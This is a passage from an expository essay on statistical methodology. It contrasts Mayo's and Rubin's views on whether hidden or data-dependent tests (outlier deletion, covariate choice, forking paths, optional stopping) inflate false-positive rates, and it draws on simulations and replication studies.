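A researcher uses a t test on 328 people to find out whether men and women differ in self-esteem. The t statistic is the difference between the two group averages divided by the size of difference that chance would typically produce. Here t(326) = 1.88, where 326 is the degrees of freedom, the number of participants minus two. The p-value is 0.061, so the difference is not significant. Because of this, the researcher removes an outlier, a participant with an extreme score, and reruns the test on the remaining 327 people. This time t(325) = 2.16 and p = 0.032. The researcher reports only the second test.

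An error statistician would treat the procedure as two tests at the 0.05 level, either of which could have produced a finding. On that view, Rubin gives the actual error rate as 1 − 0.95², or 0.098. On Rubin's own approach, the researcher has reported a decision about only one null hypothesis, the one for the trimmed sample, and the error rate for that decision is 0.05. He regards applying the 0.098 rate to that decision as the same fallacy of division he found in the jelly bean case.

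### How much one deletion adds

The 0.098 is only an upper bound, as in the jelly bean case, because the formula assumes independent tests. Rubin uses it for simplicity, but in this example it is far too high. The tests share 327 participants, so when luck makes one of them significant, it nearly always makes the other significant too. The t-values of two such tests have a correlation of about 0.99. If men and women do not differ, the chance of at least one significant result is then

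0.05 + Pr(the trimmed test rejects and the full-sample test does not) ≈ 0.05 + 0.007 = 0.057

| Correlation between the two t-values | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent tests) | 0.098 |
| 0.9 | 0.070 |
| 0.99 | 0.057 |
| 1 (identical tests) | 0.050 |

So the hidden test adds less than one false positive per hundred studies. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.025 or less, and the researcher's 0.032 would fail. But a threshold of about 0.044 is enough to keep the error rate for this pair of tests at 5 percent, and 0.032 passes. A correction that allows for the overlap raises the p-value only to just under 0.04. Mayo and Rubin disagree about the principle, but both can call the result significant if the researcher would never have tried anything beyond this one deletion.

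However, the researcher might have been willing to delete more participants. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, the two groups are equal in size, and men and women do not differ. A researcher who responds to every null result by deleting the one participant who most weakens the difference will get a false positive in about 7.5 percent of studies. Someone willing to delete sixteen participants, just under 5 percent of the sample, could usually get a significant result even if the two sample averages were identical, and would report a difference in nearly every study. Yet in a sample like Rubin's, where deleting one participant is enough, all of these researchers would stop there and publish the same sentence.

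The size of Mayo's correction therefore depends on what the researcher would have done with other data, which the researcher may not know. Rubin objects that nobody can then calculate the actual rate. Mayo accepts that one cannot always calculate it, but holds that this may itself be a reason to doubt the result, because researchers are responsible for showing that they have tested a claim well.

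The unscrupulous researcher is also a problem for Rubin, who assigns the error rate to the reported procedure. Suppose the article reported that the researcher had deleted the sixteen people whose scores most weakened the difference. Repetitions of that procedure would nearly always reject a true null hypothesis, so 0.05 would be wrong even on Rubin's view. It is right only if the article gives some other rule, such as removing anyone more than three standard deviations from the average (the standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread). The researcher can therefore make the 0.05 correct, on Rubin's view, by describing the deletions falsely.

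### Whether the trimmed sample tests a different hypothesis

Rubin grants that the two tests may address the same substantive question, but he argues that they test different statistical null hypotheses, because the test without the outlier has fewer degrees of freedom and a different specification, "outliers removed". That test therefore has a slightly different sampling distribution.

In his 2024 article, Rubin describes a researcher who runs three tests of a single null hypothesis at the 0.05 level and will reject it if any of them is significant. He agrees that the actual error rate for that decision is inflated, at 0.143. If the tests with and without the outlier share a null hypothesis, the researcher who removed it seems to be in the same position, but with two tests.

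The change in degrees of freedom is weak support for Rubin's claim. His own example of a statistical null hypothesis is μ₁ = μ₂, which states that two populations have the same average. Removing someone from the sample doesn't change that equation. It does change the t distribution, but the threshold for significance is 1.9673 with either 325 or 326 degrees of freedom. If losing one degree of freedom created a new hypothesis, no two studies of different sizes could test the same hypothesis.

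The argument from the exclusion rule is better. For Rubin, the population behind a test includes methods and conditions as well as people, so excluding extreme scorers changes the population. The null hypothesis can then be true of one population and false of the other. If a few men with extremely low scores pull the male average down to the female average, the two averages are equal in the full population but differ once extreme scorers are excluded. In that case, a researcher who rejects the null hypothesis for the population without extreme scorers has made no mistake.

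A significance test is supposed to protect against mistaking luck for a real difference. If men's and women's scores come from the same distribution, any difference between the samples is luck, and both null hypotheses are true, the one about all men and women and the one about those within three standard deviations of the average. The article will presumably make a claim about men and women in general, so any reader would consider a false positive on either test the same mistake, and the researcher has had two chances to make it.

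Mayo and Cox discuss a very similar case, in which a researcher tries different specifications of a model and keeps the one with the most significant result. They say the question and the hypothesis stay the same, but the choice changes how the result was produced, so the researcher should correct for it, though the exact size of the correction may be hard to determine. They think no correction is needed if the researcher changes the specification for a reason unrelated to significance, such as a graph showing that the relationship is curved. In that case, they think the better-fitting model makes the p-value more trustworthy.

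By that standard, deleting an outlier can be proper. For its removal to move t from 1.88 to 2.16, the outlier has to lie about four standard deviations from the average of its group, again assuming groups of equal size. If scores were normally distributed, only about one in seventy samples of this size would include a score that extreme, so a researcher might reasonably suspect a typing error. A researcher who checked for such scores before comparing the groups, and would have removed this one whatever the result, effectively ran only one test. In Rubin's example, though, the researcher removed the outlier because the p-value was 0.061.

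Mayo's approach therefore gives different verdicts on the same analysis of the same 327 scores, depending on whether the researcher planned to exclude the outlier or did so only after a null result. Many people find it odd that the evidence should depend on this. Mayo accepts it and says that one cannot judge how well supported a hypothesis is without considering the rule that led to it.

### Why Rubin leaves the search out

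Rubin could drop the claim about two hypotheses and still hold that the search should not enter the calculation. He relies on a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between the context of discovery, which covers how a person arrived at an idea, and the context of justification, which covers the argument for it, put into logical order afterward. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, and chemists do not doubt the structure because of that.

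Rubin places p-hacking in the context of discovery. On this view, the researcher ran the test without the outlier because the first p-value of 0.061 was disappointing, but anyone can examine the second test's rationale and arithmetic without knowing this. Mayo places the selection of hypotheses and data in the context of justification. She and Cox object that a researcher who lets the result influence the specification has changed the procedure behind the p-value. Rubin replies that the researcher has changed only how they arrived at the procedure.

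This reply works for Kekulé because his idea came from a daydream, and chemists tested it on evidence that had not suggested it. The researcher with the outlier chose the trimmed test after seeing the result for the same scores with the outlier included. Popper may be right that a hypothesis's origin is irrelevant to its validity, but the origin does affect whether a particular set of data can test it independently.

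Rubin also appeals to Popper's requirement that other people must be able to repeat a scientific test. Another team can recruit 328 people, remove outliers by the stated rule and run a t test, but it cannot repeat a hidden procedure. Rubin therefore argues that the error statistical approach has trouble meeting Popper's requirement. But the team cannot repeat the procedure only because the researcher did not report it, and one more sentence in the article would fix that. Popper's requirement seems to count at least as much against the researcher who hid the test as against the critic who asks about it. Rubin wrote in 2024 that none of his arguments condone dishonesty or the nondisclosure of potentially relevant information.

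The two sides also have different repetitions in mind. Mayo argued in 1996 that the nominal rate misrepresents what one should expect in later experiments. Rubin answers that an exact replication would repeat the reported test, for which 0.05 is correct. He is right about the replication, since a second team that follows the published method will find a significant difference 5 percent of the time if men and women do not differ. But we learn little from this about how easily the original researcher could have found one.

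The gap matters for Rubin's account of the replication crisis. He holds that Type I errors cause no more failed replications than expected from the nominal level, and he attributes the excess to unrecognized systematic errors. If a thousand researchers studied differences that do not exist, and each was willing to delete up to sixteen participants, nearly all of them would announce a finding, compared with about fifty if they had run planned tests. Later teams would fail to reproduce about 95 percent of those findings. Rubin can classify the improper deletions as systematic errors, since he counts mistakes in cleaning data among them. He and Mayo would then agree that the deletions caused the failures but disagree about what to call them.

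### Fisher's imaginary populations

Rubin supports the idea that an error rate is always hypothetical by quoting Fisher, who wrote in 1956 that significance tests "do not generally lead to any probability statements about the real world". If the repetitions are only imagined, the word "actual" describes nothing, and the reported hypothesis seems a natural guide to which repetitions to imagine.

Fisher's support is limited, however. *R.A. Fisher* (2019), a blog post, reprints the summary of a 1955 paper in which Fisher lists "repeated sampling from the same population" among phrases that he says have misled mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences. That remark counts against Mayo, whose argument depends on how a procedure would behave if researchers repeated it. But it also counts against talk of a Type I error rate, Neyman and Pearson's term for a frequency over repeated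 samples. Rubin acknowledges that a follower of Fisher would instead refer to a probability attached to a single decision.

Fisher also did not think that any imaginary population would do. Rubin himself cites Fisher's caution that a researcher has many populations to choose from and that the most obvious choice can easily mislead. In the 1955 paper, Fisher traced the political notion that statistics can prove anything to the practice of presenting only a selected part of the available data. The researcher with the outlier has done this on a small scale. In her post *capitalizing on chance* (2013), Mayo argues that reporting p-values the same way regardless of selection distorts Fisher's tests as much as Neyman and Pearson's, even if the statistical model is approximately right.

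Mayo admitted in 1996 that she was taking sides on which procedure is the actual one, and she does not claim that the facts alone determine it. She treats describing the procedure as part of choosing a suitable test. The researcher decides which mistake to guard against, and that decision determines what counts as a repetition. If the mistake is to take a chance difference between men and women for a real one, then both t tests were opportunities to make it. She thinks the error probabilities themselves are objective once somebody has chosen the test.

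Rubin relies on this separation when he extends her tolerance of hopeful or self-interested researchers to researchers who pick a test by its result, quoting her words "however that test was chosen". But hope does not make a significant result more likely once the test is fixed, whereas choosing between two tests by their results does.

### What the Texas sharpshooter can correctly calculate

In his most general argument, Rubin reads an error rate as a conditional statement. If the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were true, and random sampling were the only source of error, the test would reject the null hypothesis no more than 5 percent of the time. This statement can be true even when all of its conditions are false. Rubin compares it to the argument that all cats are gray, x is a cat, and therefore x is gray, which is logically valid even though most cats are not gray.

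Mayo also reasons from assumptions she does not believe, such as the joint null hypothesis in her answer to Rothman. She calls these i-assumptions, meaning assumptions made to draw out their implications. Rubin extends the idea to everything else a test assumes, which the researcher provisionally accepts for the calculation. Mayo instead requires researchers to check the other assumptions, because if one of them is badly wrong, the stated error rate may be far from the real one.

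The Texas sharpshooter, who paints the target after firing, shows why this matters. Suppose he fires twenty shots blindfolded at a barn wall divided into a hundred squares, and each shot is equally likely to hit any square. The chance that two or more shots hit a square named in advance is about 1.7 percent. The chance that at least one square gets two or more hits is about 87 percent, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in fairly small groups. He finds such a square, paints a bull's-eye on it, and tells a friend that he hit his target twice.

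Rubin considers the 1.7 percent valid because it describes the procedure the sharpshooter reported, in which the target was painted before the shots were fired. In this view, the fraud doesn't invalidate the figure, just as lying about your weight doesn't change the random error of a bathroom scale. Mayo considers the 87 percent the relevant figure because painting the target was part of the process that produced the score.

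Neither side disputes either number. But the friend can't tell from the 1.7 percent whether luck explains the two hits, because the figure would be the same whether the target was painted before the shots or after them. A blindfolded man could quote it truthfully, in Rubin's sense, in 87 percent of his attempts. A valid argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion unless its premises are true, and here the friend would need to know when the target was painted.

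A reader of the self-esteem study faces the same problem. According to Mayo and Cox, a small p-value has three possible explanations: the null hypothesis is false, chance has been extreme, or the basis of the test is flawed, which makes the stated probability wrong. To treat 0.032 as evidence against chance, the reader must first rule out a flawed basis. Rubin's error rate cannot help, because it stays at 0.05 by design, however flawed the basis is. In *Auditing* (2018), Mayo says that if a method cannot distinguish a high score due to an effective drug from one due to hunting through the data, that alone discredits the inference.

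Rubin accepts much of this. He says that nobody can separate a statistical inference from its assumptions, and that only a substantive claim can stand alone. He would test that claim through critical discussion among researchers, who can ask whether a finding holds with the outlier included. An advantage over searching for hidden tests is that they can also suggest analyses the original researcher never thought of running.

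This answer is reasonable for outliers, since reviewers often ask about them. But Rubin also says that a significance test aims to tentatively rule out random sampling error, and a number that holds whatever the researcher did cannot do that alone. The reader has to find out what the researcher did, which is the kind of inquiry Mayo calls an audit.

Rubin drafts an honest version of the report. In it, the researcher says that one outlier lay beyond three standard deviations and gives both p-values, 0.061 with the outlier and 0.032 without it. Rubin would still assign each test an error rate of 0.05, even though the first result prompted the second test, while Mayo would make a small correction. Readers of this version can see that the label "significant" depends on one person out of 328 and that the evidence against chance is modest either way.

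## The "When I'm Sixty-Four" experiment

In 2011 three psychologists obtained a significant result that cannot be true, reported it as an ordinary researcher might, and then disclosed what they had left out. By contrast, green jelly beans might really cause acne, and men and women might really differ in self-esteem, so readers of those studies could not be sure the findings were false.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reports two small experiments on undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. In one, the researchers randomly assigned thirty students to hear either "Hot Potato", a children's song by the Wiggles, or "Kalimba", an instrumental piece. Students who heard the children's song said they felt older (p = 0.033). In the other, twenty students heard either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or "Kalimba", then gave their date of birth and their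 father's age. The researchers compared the students' ages with an analysis of covariance, which estimates the difference between two averages after allowing for another variable, called a covariate, in this case father's age. The adjusted average age was 20.1 years in the Beatles group and 21.5 in the "Kalimba" group (p = 0.040), a statistically significant result for the impossible conclusion that hearing a song makes people younger.

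A song cannot change a date of birth, so the substantive claim is false. The statistical null hypothesis is also true, because the students' ages were fixed before the experiment and chance alone decided who heard which song. Any age difference between the groups, with or without adjustment for father's age, was therefore due to chance. This makes the significant result (p = 0.040) a known Type I error, which researchers can hardly ever say about a published result.

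In his 2024 article, Rubin suggests another reading, that the result may be a statistical true positive that the researchers misinterpreted. It would then be an example of what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "crud", meaning real but theoretically trivial differences, and the mistake would be theoretical, which error rates do not cover. But a definition of crud that Rubin quotes in his 2026 article ties it to correlational research, where almost every variable has some causal connection to every other. Random assignment removes those connections. The groups could differ for a real reason only if the assignment went wrong, for instance if the experimenters had played the Beatles in the early sessions and younger students had signed up first. Nothing in the published account suggests this.

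### What the full report added

The researchers had actually tested 34 students, and the other 14 had heard "Hot Potato". They analyzed the data after every session of about ten students and had not decided in advance when to stop. They had also asked twelve questions, but the short report mentioned only those about date of birth and father's age. The rest included mother's age, gender, political orientation, how old the students felt, and how often they referred to the past as "the good old days".

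Before adjustment for father's age, the Beatles group averaged 20.3 years and the "Kalimba" group 21.2 (p = 0.33). The finding therefore depended entirely on that covariate, one of many the researchers could have used. The short report met the standards of the time, but Simmons and colleagues thought the full version would be "all but impossible to publish".

Rubin would put the error rate for the reported test at 0.05, while Mayo's rate has to cover the dropped group, the other questions and the repeated analyses. Nobody can calculate Mayo's rate exactly, because nobody knows what else the researchers would have tried. Simmons and colleagues rejected a Bonferroni-style correction for much the same reason. Instead, they asked authors to disclose every variable and condition, and to give the results without a covariate whenever an analysis included one.

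### What the simulations count

To find out how much such choices matter, Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments in which the treatment has no effect. They drew 15,000 samples for each scenario, starting with twenty observations per group, and ran a set of analyses on each sample. They counted a sample as a false positive if at least one analysis was significant.

| What the researcher could vary | Samples with at least one p-value below 0.05 | Samples with at least one p-value below 0.01 |
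|---|---|---|
| Outcome: either of two measures (correlated at 0.5) or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Sample size: ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Covariate: allowing for gender, or for a different effect on men and women | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Conditions: reporting any two of three groups, or a trend across all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% | 3.3% |
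| Outcome, sample size and covariate | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Each practice alone roughly doubles the 5 percent rate or raises it by about half. As with the deleted outlier, overlap between the tests keeps these figures down. Three independent tests would give 14.3 percent, compared with 9.5 percent in the outcome row. Combining the practices multiplies the number of possible analyses. The 60.7 percent in the last row is about the rate that eighteen independent tests would produce, so a researcher with one experiment and four ordinary choices is nearly as likely to get a false finding as the scientists who tested twenty colors of jelly bean.

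Rubin objects to the simulations for the same reason as in the jelly bean case. The rate of "at least one significant analysis" is the error rate for a joint null hypothesis, which in the outcome row is that the treatment affects neither measure nor their average. He accepts that 9.5 percent is correct for that hypothesis, but considers it irrelevant to a researcher who reports a conclusion about one measure. He also disputes the article's subtitle, which says that undisclosed flexibility "allows presenting anything as significant". In his view, flexibility only makes it easier to reject the joint hypothesis, and that rejection supports no more than an empty statement such as "The study's effect was significant."

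His objection fits some rows better than others. In the covariate row, a sample counts if the treatment seems to work differently for men and women, even if it has no overall effect. A test for that difference is nearly independent of the test for an overall effect, so these two tests alone would produce at least one false rejection in almost 10 percent of samples. Claiming that a treatment works differently for men and women is different from claiming that it works. But in the sample-size row, both tests address the same question about the same experiment, and most readers would count a false rejection by either as the same mistake.

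The song experiment resembles the sample-size row. Random assignment of the songs made the null hypothesis about the students' ages true, whichever covariate the researchers chose and whichever two groups they compared. The joint null hypothesis therefore amounts to a single claim, that hearing a song does not change anyone's age, and the article appeared to refute that claim. Rubin can still reply, as he does about green jelly beans, that the article reported only one test.

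The nominal rate also does not explain how the researchers got two significant results. If neither song had any effect and each experiment had been a single planned test, both would have come out significant about once in 400 attempts. With all four kinds of flexibility in each experiment, the chance would be about 37 percent (0.607²). Both figures assume that the researchers did not discard other experiments that failed, which would be another form of selection.

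Rubin would challenge such findings by criticizing the theory behind them. He would ask what larger theory explains rejuvenation by song, how it justifies adjusting for father's age, and what other evidence bears on it. These questions are enough to reject the Beatles result without looking for unreported tests. They are less useful against the result for the children's song, since hearing one could make students feel old. It could also make them feel young, and the abstract that Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2014) published with their data says that the song made people feel younger, the opposite of what the original article reports. Theory gives a reader little basis for rejecting either version.

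### Newer simulations

In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) collected twelve p-hacking strategies from the literature and simulated each one, again with no real effect. They used samples of 30 to 300 and generated 30,000 data sets for each setting. A researcher who can choose among ten unrelated outcome measures gets a false positive about 40 percent of the time, as the formula 1 − 0.95¹⁰ predicts, and larger samples do not lower this rate.

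Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulation of outliers shows what can happen when the researcher in Rubin's self-esteem example has more options. They gave their simulated researchers up to twelve methods of identifying outliers, and at least three tests for each method. With all twelve methods, the false positive rate rose to almost 30 percent. That is far above the 5.7 percent for a single deletion, but far below the 84 percent that 36 independent tests would give, because the tests share most of their data. Researchers have this kind of freedom in practice. Simmons and colleagues looked through about thirty articles in one psychology journal and found that researchers who discarded slow responses had set the cutoff anywhere from one second to five.

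Covariates had a strong effect only when they were related to the outcome. Father's age meets this condition because older students tend to have older fathers.

Stefan and Schönbrodt count the same event as the 2011 simulations, so Rubin's objection applies to them too. But they distinguish p-hacking from inventing a new hypothesis to suit the data. They define p-hacking as keeping the same conceptual hypothesis and changing the analysis until the data support it. The twelve outlier methods fit this definition well. The ten outcome measures fit it less well, and Stefan and Schönbrodt call such cases borderline.

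Simulations show what would happen if researchers behaved in a certain way, but not how often they do. In a survey that Stefan and Schönbrodt cite, more than 60 percent of researchers admitted to having reported outcome measures selectively. About 38 percent had decided whether to exclude data after seeing how this would affect the results, and about 28 percent had left out some of a study's conditions. It is hard to tell from these figures how many published findings depend on such choices.

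The simulations are also easy to misread as a warning against large samples. A sample size fixed in advance gives a 5 percent false-positive rate whether it is large or small. The rate rises when researchers add participants because the first result disappointed them. In a look back at their article, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 paper that cited it to defend a small sample, on the grounds that an unnecessarily large one could have biased the results toward a false positive.

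### Analyses that nobody ran

In these simulations, the researcher runs several tests and hides some of them. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one test. They regret that words like "fishing" became popular, because researchers who know they ran one analysis conclude that the criticism does not apply to them.

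Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices made in the analysis, such as whom to exclude, which covariates to include and which groups to compare. In a planned test, φ is fixed before anyone sees the data. In fishing, the researcher tries many values of φ and reports the best result. The intermediate case is T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher makes one set of choices and runs one test, but would have chosen differently if the data had been different.

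Suppose a treatment has no effect on men or on women, and a study includes equal numbers of both. The researcher sees in the data which sex shows the clearer difference, thinks of a good reason why the treatment should work for that sex, and tests only that group at the 5 percent level. The result is significant whenever a test on either sex would have been, so the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 percent, even though the researcher calculated only one p-value and has no failed test to hide.

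If the researcher had tossed a coin to decide which sex to test, the error rate would have stayed at 5 percent. Whether a choice made after seeing the data raises the error rate depends on how closely the choice follows the test result. Gelman and Loken claim that forking paths have the same effect as deliberate fishing. This is true of a researcher who tests whichever sex shows the clearer difference, but many real choices must fall between that and a coin toss.

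*The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), an edited version of Gelman and Loken's essay, compares two 2013 studies from the same psychology journal. Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Kristina Durante and her colleagues reported that ovulation made single women more likely to vote for Barack Obama and married women more likely to vote for Mitt Romney. The two teams used different rules for excluding participants and counted different days as fertile. Beall and Tracy reported an overall effect, while Durante's team reported one that depended on whether a woman was married. In reply to criticism, Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but answer that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones,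 and that the data may have influenced which of these the researchers tested.

Mayo's version of the actual procedure includes the tests that a researcher ran but did not report, which a complete report would reveal. If forking paths count, the procedure also includes tests that the researcher would have run on data that never occurred. When the American Statistical Association was drafting its 2016 statement on p-values, Gelman objected in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that disclosing every analysis was not enough, because readers would also need to know what the researcher would have done with other data.

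Gelman and Loken admit that it might seem unfair to criticize researchers for something they did not do, but they reply that p-values already depend on data that nobody observed. In the valerian study, the p-value of 0.048 includes the probability of fourteen or more good nights, although the researcher observed thirteen. Anyone who accepts that calculation also has to say how the researcher would have analyzed the unobserved data.

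Rubin gives the same answer as he does about the jelly beans, that the reported test already settles this. If an article says that the analysis allowed for father's age, its error rate refers to imaginary repetitions that also allow for it. Forking paths also strengthen his complaint that nobody can compute the actual rate. A researcher might be able to list every test they ran, but hardly anyone could list the choices they would have made for every possible set of data. If the error rate must cover those choices, even an honest researcher cannot state one for an exploratory study. Rubin takes this as a reason to give up the actual procedure as the standard. Gelman accepts the difficulty but advises researchers to give up null hypothesis tests instead. Preregistration avoids the dispute by fixing φ in advance.

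### Why findings fail to replicate

The American Scientist essay describes a study in which the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found that people with extreme political views tended to perceive shades of gray as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they checked for forking paths by repeating the experiment on a large new sample with a fixed plan. If their first estimate of the effect was right, the repeat had a 99 percent chance of being significant, but its p-value was 0.59.

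Critics often complain that small p-values are too easy to get. Mayo asks why, in that case, they are so hard to get again when replicators follow a fixed plan. She answers that the original researchers had freedom that the replicators gave up, and she has written that inflated error rates are "at the heart of obstacles to replication". Rubin quotes this line and disagrees. He instead blames unrecognized systematic errors, including hidden moderators, which are unnoticed conditions on which an effect depends. If a moderator differs between two studies, the original finding and the failed replication can both be correct. Auditing the original study would not help, because an auditor can check only for errors that somebody has thought of.

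The most extensive recent evidence comes from Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They used the original materials where they could, preregistered each replication, and had its plan reviewed in advance. The typical replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported.

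Of the 274 claims, 151 (55 percent) gave a significant result with the original pattern. When each paper counts equally, the figure is 49 percent, while 40 percent gave no significant result and nearly 10 percent gave a significant result with an opposing pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The success rate varied from 29 to 75 percent across thirteen ways of defining success. It also varied from 42.5 to 63 percent across six disciplines, but those differences were well within what chance would produce.

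A success rate of about half does not show whether Mayo or Rubin is right. Suppose that original studies detect real effects 80 percent of the time, that replications almost never miss one, and that false positives are the only reason for failure. With a false positive rate of 5 percent in the original tests, about half of the significant findings would replicate if one in eighteen tested hypotheses were true. If flexible analysis raised that rate to 31 percent, as in the simulation with three kinds of flexibility, about one in four would have to be true to give the same success rate. The replication record alone does not show which case describes the social sciences, and hidden moderators would add more possibilities.

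If researchers tested true hypotheses only one time in eighteen and kept to a 5 percent error rate, about 9 percent of their tests would be significant. Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of the results reported in a subsample of 200 papers were significant. Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, in *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, found a similar mismatch in 515 studies that tried to link psychological traits to brain measures. The studies were typically far too small to detect the effects they tested for, yet they still reported positive findings. Null results are clearly going missing, and a hidden moderator would not explain their absence.

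Nonsignificant results could go missing in two ways. Researchers may keep analyzing a data set until something is significant, or they may run one honest test and never publish the failures. The second practice leaves the error rate of each test at 5 percent, even by Mayo's reckoning. A lower share of significant results in registered reports, which a journal accepts before the results exist, than in ordinary papers would point to selection. It would not show which kind, because registered reports restrict both the choice of analysis and the decision to publish. The contrast between Tyner and colleagues' replications and the original studies has the same limitation.

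In 80 percent of the papers for which Tyner and colleagues could compare effect sizes, the replication found a smaller effect, which also points to selection. If unnoticed differences in conditions were the only cause, we would expect many effects to grow. But results that are published because they are significant tend to be overestimates, even when the effect is real. Rubin could reply that researchers choose conditions in which they expect a strong effect, so most changes would weaken it.

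The opposing results support Rubin. If an original finding was a false positive, a replication should give a significant result in the opposite direction only 2.5 percent of the time. Even if all 164 papers had reported false positives, we would expect about four opposing results, but Tyner and colleagues found sixteen. Some of these may be milder disagreements than a reversal, since some claims describe a more complicated pattern than a single direction. But chance alone is unlikely to explain all of them, and real effects that change with the circumstances are a plausible explanation.

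More direct evidence of p-hacking comes from the distribution of p-values. Real effects produce many very small p-values, while trying analyses until one is significant produces many just below 0.05. Stefan and Schönbrodt describe a comparison by Simonsohn and colleagues of articles that reported results only with a covariate, as in the Beatles study, and articles that reported them both with and without it. The p-values clustered near 0.05 in the first group, and very small ones were more common in the second. Hidden moderators would not explain that difference. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) searched the text of published articles and concluded that p-hacking is widespread but that its effect seems weak compared with the real effects being measured. They thought it probably does not drastically change the conclusions of meta-analyses,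 which pool the results of many studies.

Hidden moderators are harder to look for, because anyone can propose one after a replication fails. *Studies reporting bodily feedback effects on motivation have poor evidentiary value* discusses a proposal that replicators should record the experimenters' emotions and personalities. The original studies had not recorded these, so no replicator could match them, and the theory did not specify which ones would suffice. Rubin agrees that researchers should try to specify hidden moderators and test for them in later studies. Tyner and colleagues list unrecognized moderators, chance, and flaws in the replication itself as possible reasons for a failed replication.

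A conceptual replication, which tests the same general idea by different means, can hide selective reporting. Simmons and colleagues presented the Beatles experiment as a conceptual replication of the one with the children's song, which let them change the song, the outcome and the comparison. The students in the Beatles experiment also said how old they felt, and on that question the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.168).

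## Collecting data until the result is significant

The researchers in the Beatles experiment kept testing their data as they collected more, which methodologists call optional stopping, or data peeking. These repeated tests all address the same question, unlike the tests of twenty jelly bean colors. The debate over optional stopping also includes a third group, mostly Bayesians, who agree with Rubin that hidden tests do not matter but reject his reasons.

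### Two looks at valerian

Suppose the valerian researcher now measures sleep in minutes and tests whether the average difference between the tea night and the placebo night is zero. The first 100 volunteers give p = 0.13. The researcher recruits another 100, who alone would also have given p = 0.13, and tests all 200 together. This gives p = 0.03, because chance is less likely to produce an average difference of that size in a larger sample. The researcher publishes an article about 200 volunteers and leaves out the test at 100.

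Imagine a thousand researchers doing the same with a useless tea, all of them willing to stop at 200. About 50 get a significant result at 100 and publish it. The other 950 continue, and about 33 of them get a significant result at 200. That is 3.5 percent of those who continue. It is less than 5 percent because half of the data in the later test come from volunteers whose results were already unremarkable. The total is

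0.05 + 0.95 × 0.035 ≈ 0.083

Each test on its own rejects a true null hypothesis 5 percent of the time. The overall rate is higher because each researcher has two chances to reject it. If all thousand had waited for 200 volunteers, about 50 would have had a significant result, including only 17 of the 50 who stopped at 100.

The researcher's own p-value needs a similar adjustment. By a common convention, a study that stops early with a significant result counts as more extreme than one that continues. The probability of a result at least as extreme as the researcher's is then about 0.07, which is 0.05 for stopping at 100 plus about 0.02 for continuing and getting a result at least as strong at 200.

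Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated error rates for longer series of tests in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). They found that it does not take a very large number of tests for the error rate to become noticeably high. The table gives the rates for normally distributed measurements, equally spaced looks and a threshold of 0.05 at each look, with the rates for independent tests for comparison.

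| Number of looks | Chance of a false rejection | Same number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.142 | 0.226 |
| 10 | 0.193 | 0.401 |
| 100 | 0.374 | 0.994 |
| 1,000 | 0.530 | almost 1 |

The rates in the middle column are lower because, as Daniël Lakens explains in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, each look combines the old data with the new. They are lower still for yes-or-no outcomes, partly because a count cannot be significant before the sixth observation. Even five successes out of five give a two-sided p-value of 0.06. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a blog post by Statistics in Seattle, simulated a researcher who tests after every observation. The researcher had falsely rejected the null hypothesis about 17 percent of the time by 50 observations and about 26 percent of the time by 150.

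### Why endless looking always succeeds

A researcher who keeps collecting data and testing it is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. The average difference for a useless tea gets closer to zero as the sample grows, but the difference needed for significance also shrinks, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Chance differences shrink at the same rate, so the ratio of the observed difference to the one needed for significance keeps fluctuating however large the sample gets.

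The researcher is certain to get a significant result eventually. Suppose they look only at 100 volunteers, then 10,000, then a million, and so on. At each later look, the earlier volunteers make up only 1 percent of the sample, so the result depends almost entirely on new data. Whatever the earlier results were, the test has at least a 4.8 percent chance of being significant. The chance of no rejection in k further looks is therefore at most 0.952 to the power k, which falls toward zero as k increases. Adding looks in between cannot delay the first rejection. But it may take a very long time, since almost half of the researchers in the table still have no significant result after 1,000 looks.

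The remedy is to plan the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. Klim McPherson, who co-wrote the 1969 article, explained this to doctors in a 1974 note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes how he showed that a threshold of 0.0107 at each of ten looks keeps the overall error rate at 5 percent. McPherson also wanted the trial's protocol to state the number and timing of the looks. American and European drug regulators endorsed designs with planned looks in 1998. With two looks, the threshold is 0.029, so the valerian result of 0.03 would just miss it.

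Mayo therefore does not object to stopping early. Simmons and colleagues asked authors to choose their stopping rule before collecting data. In *Auditing*, she says she would relax this and ask them to report how their stopping plan alters the error probability.

### Whether each look tests the same hypothesis

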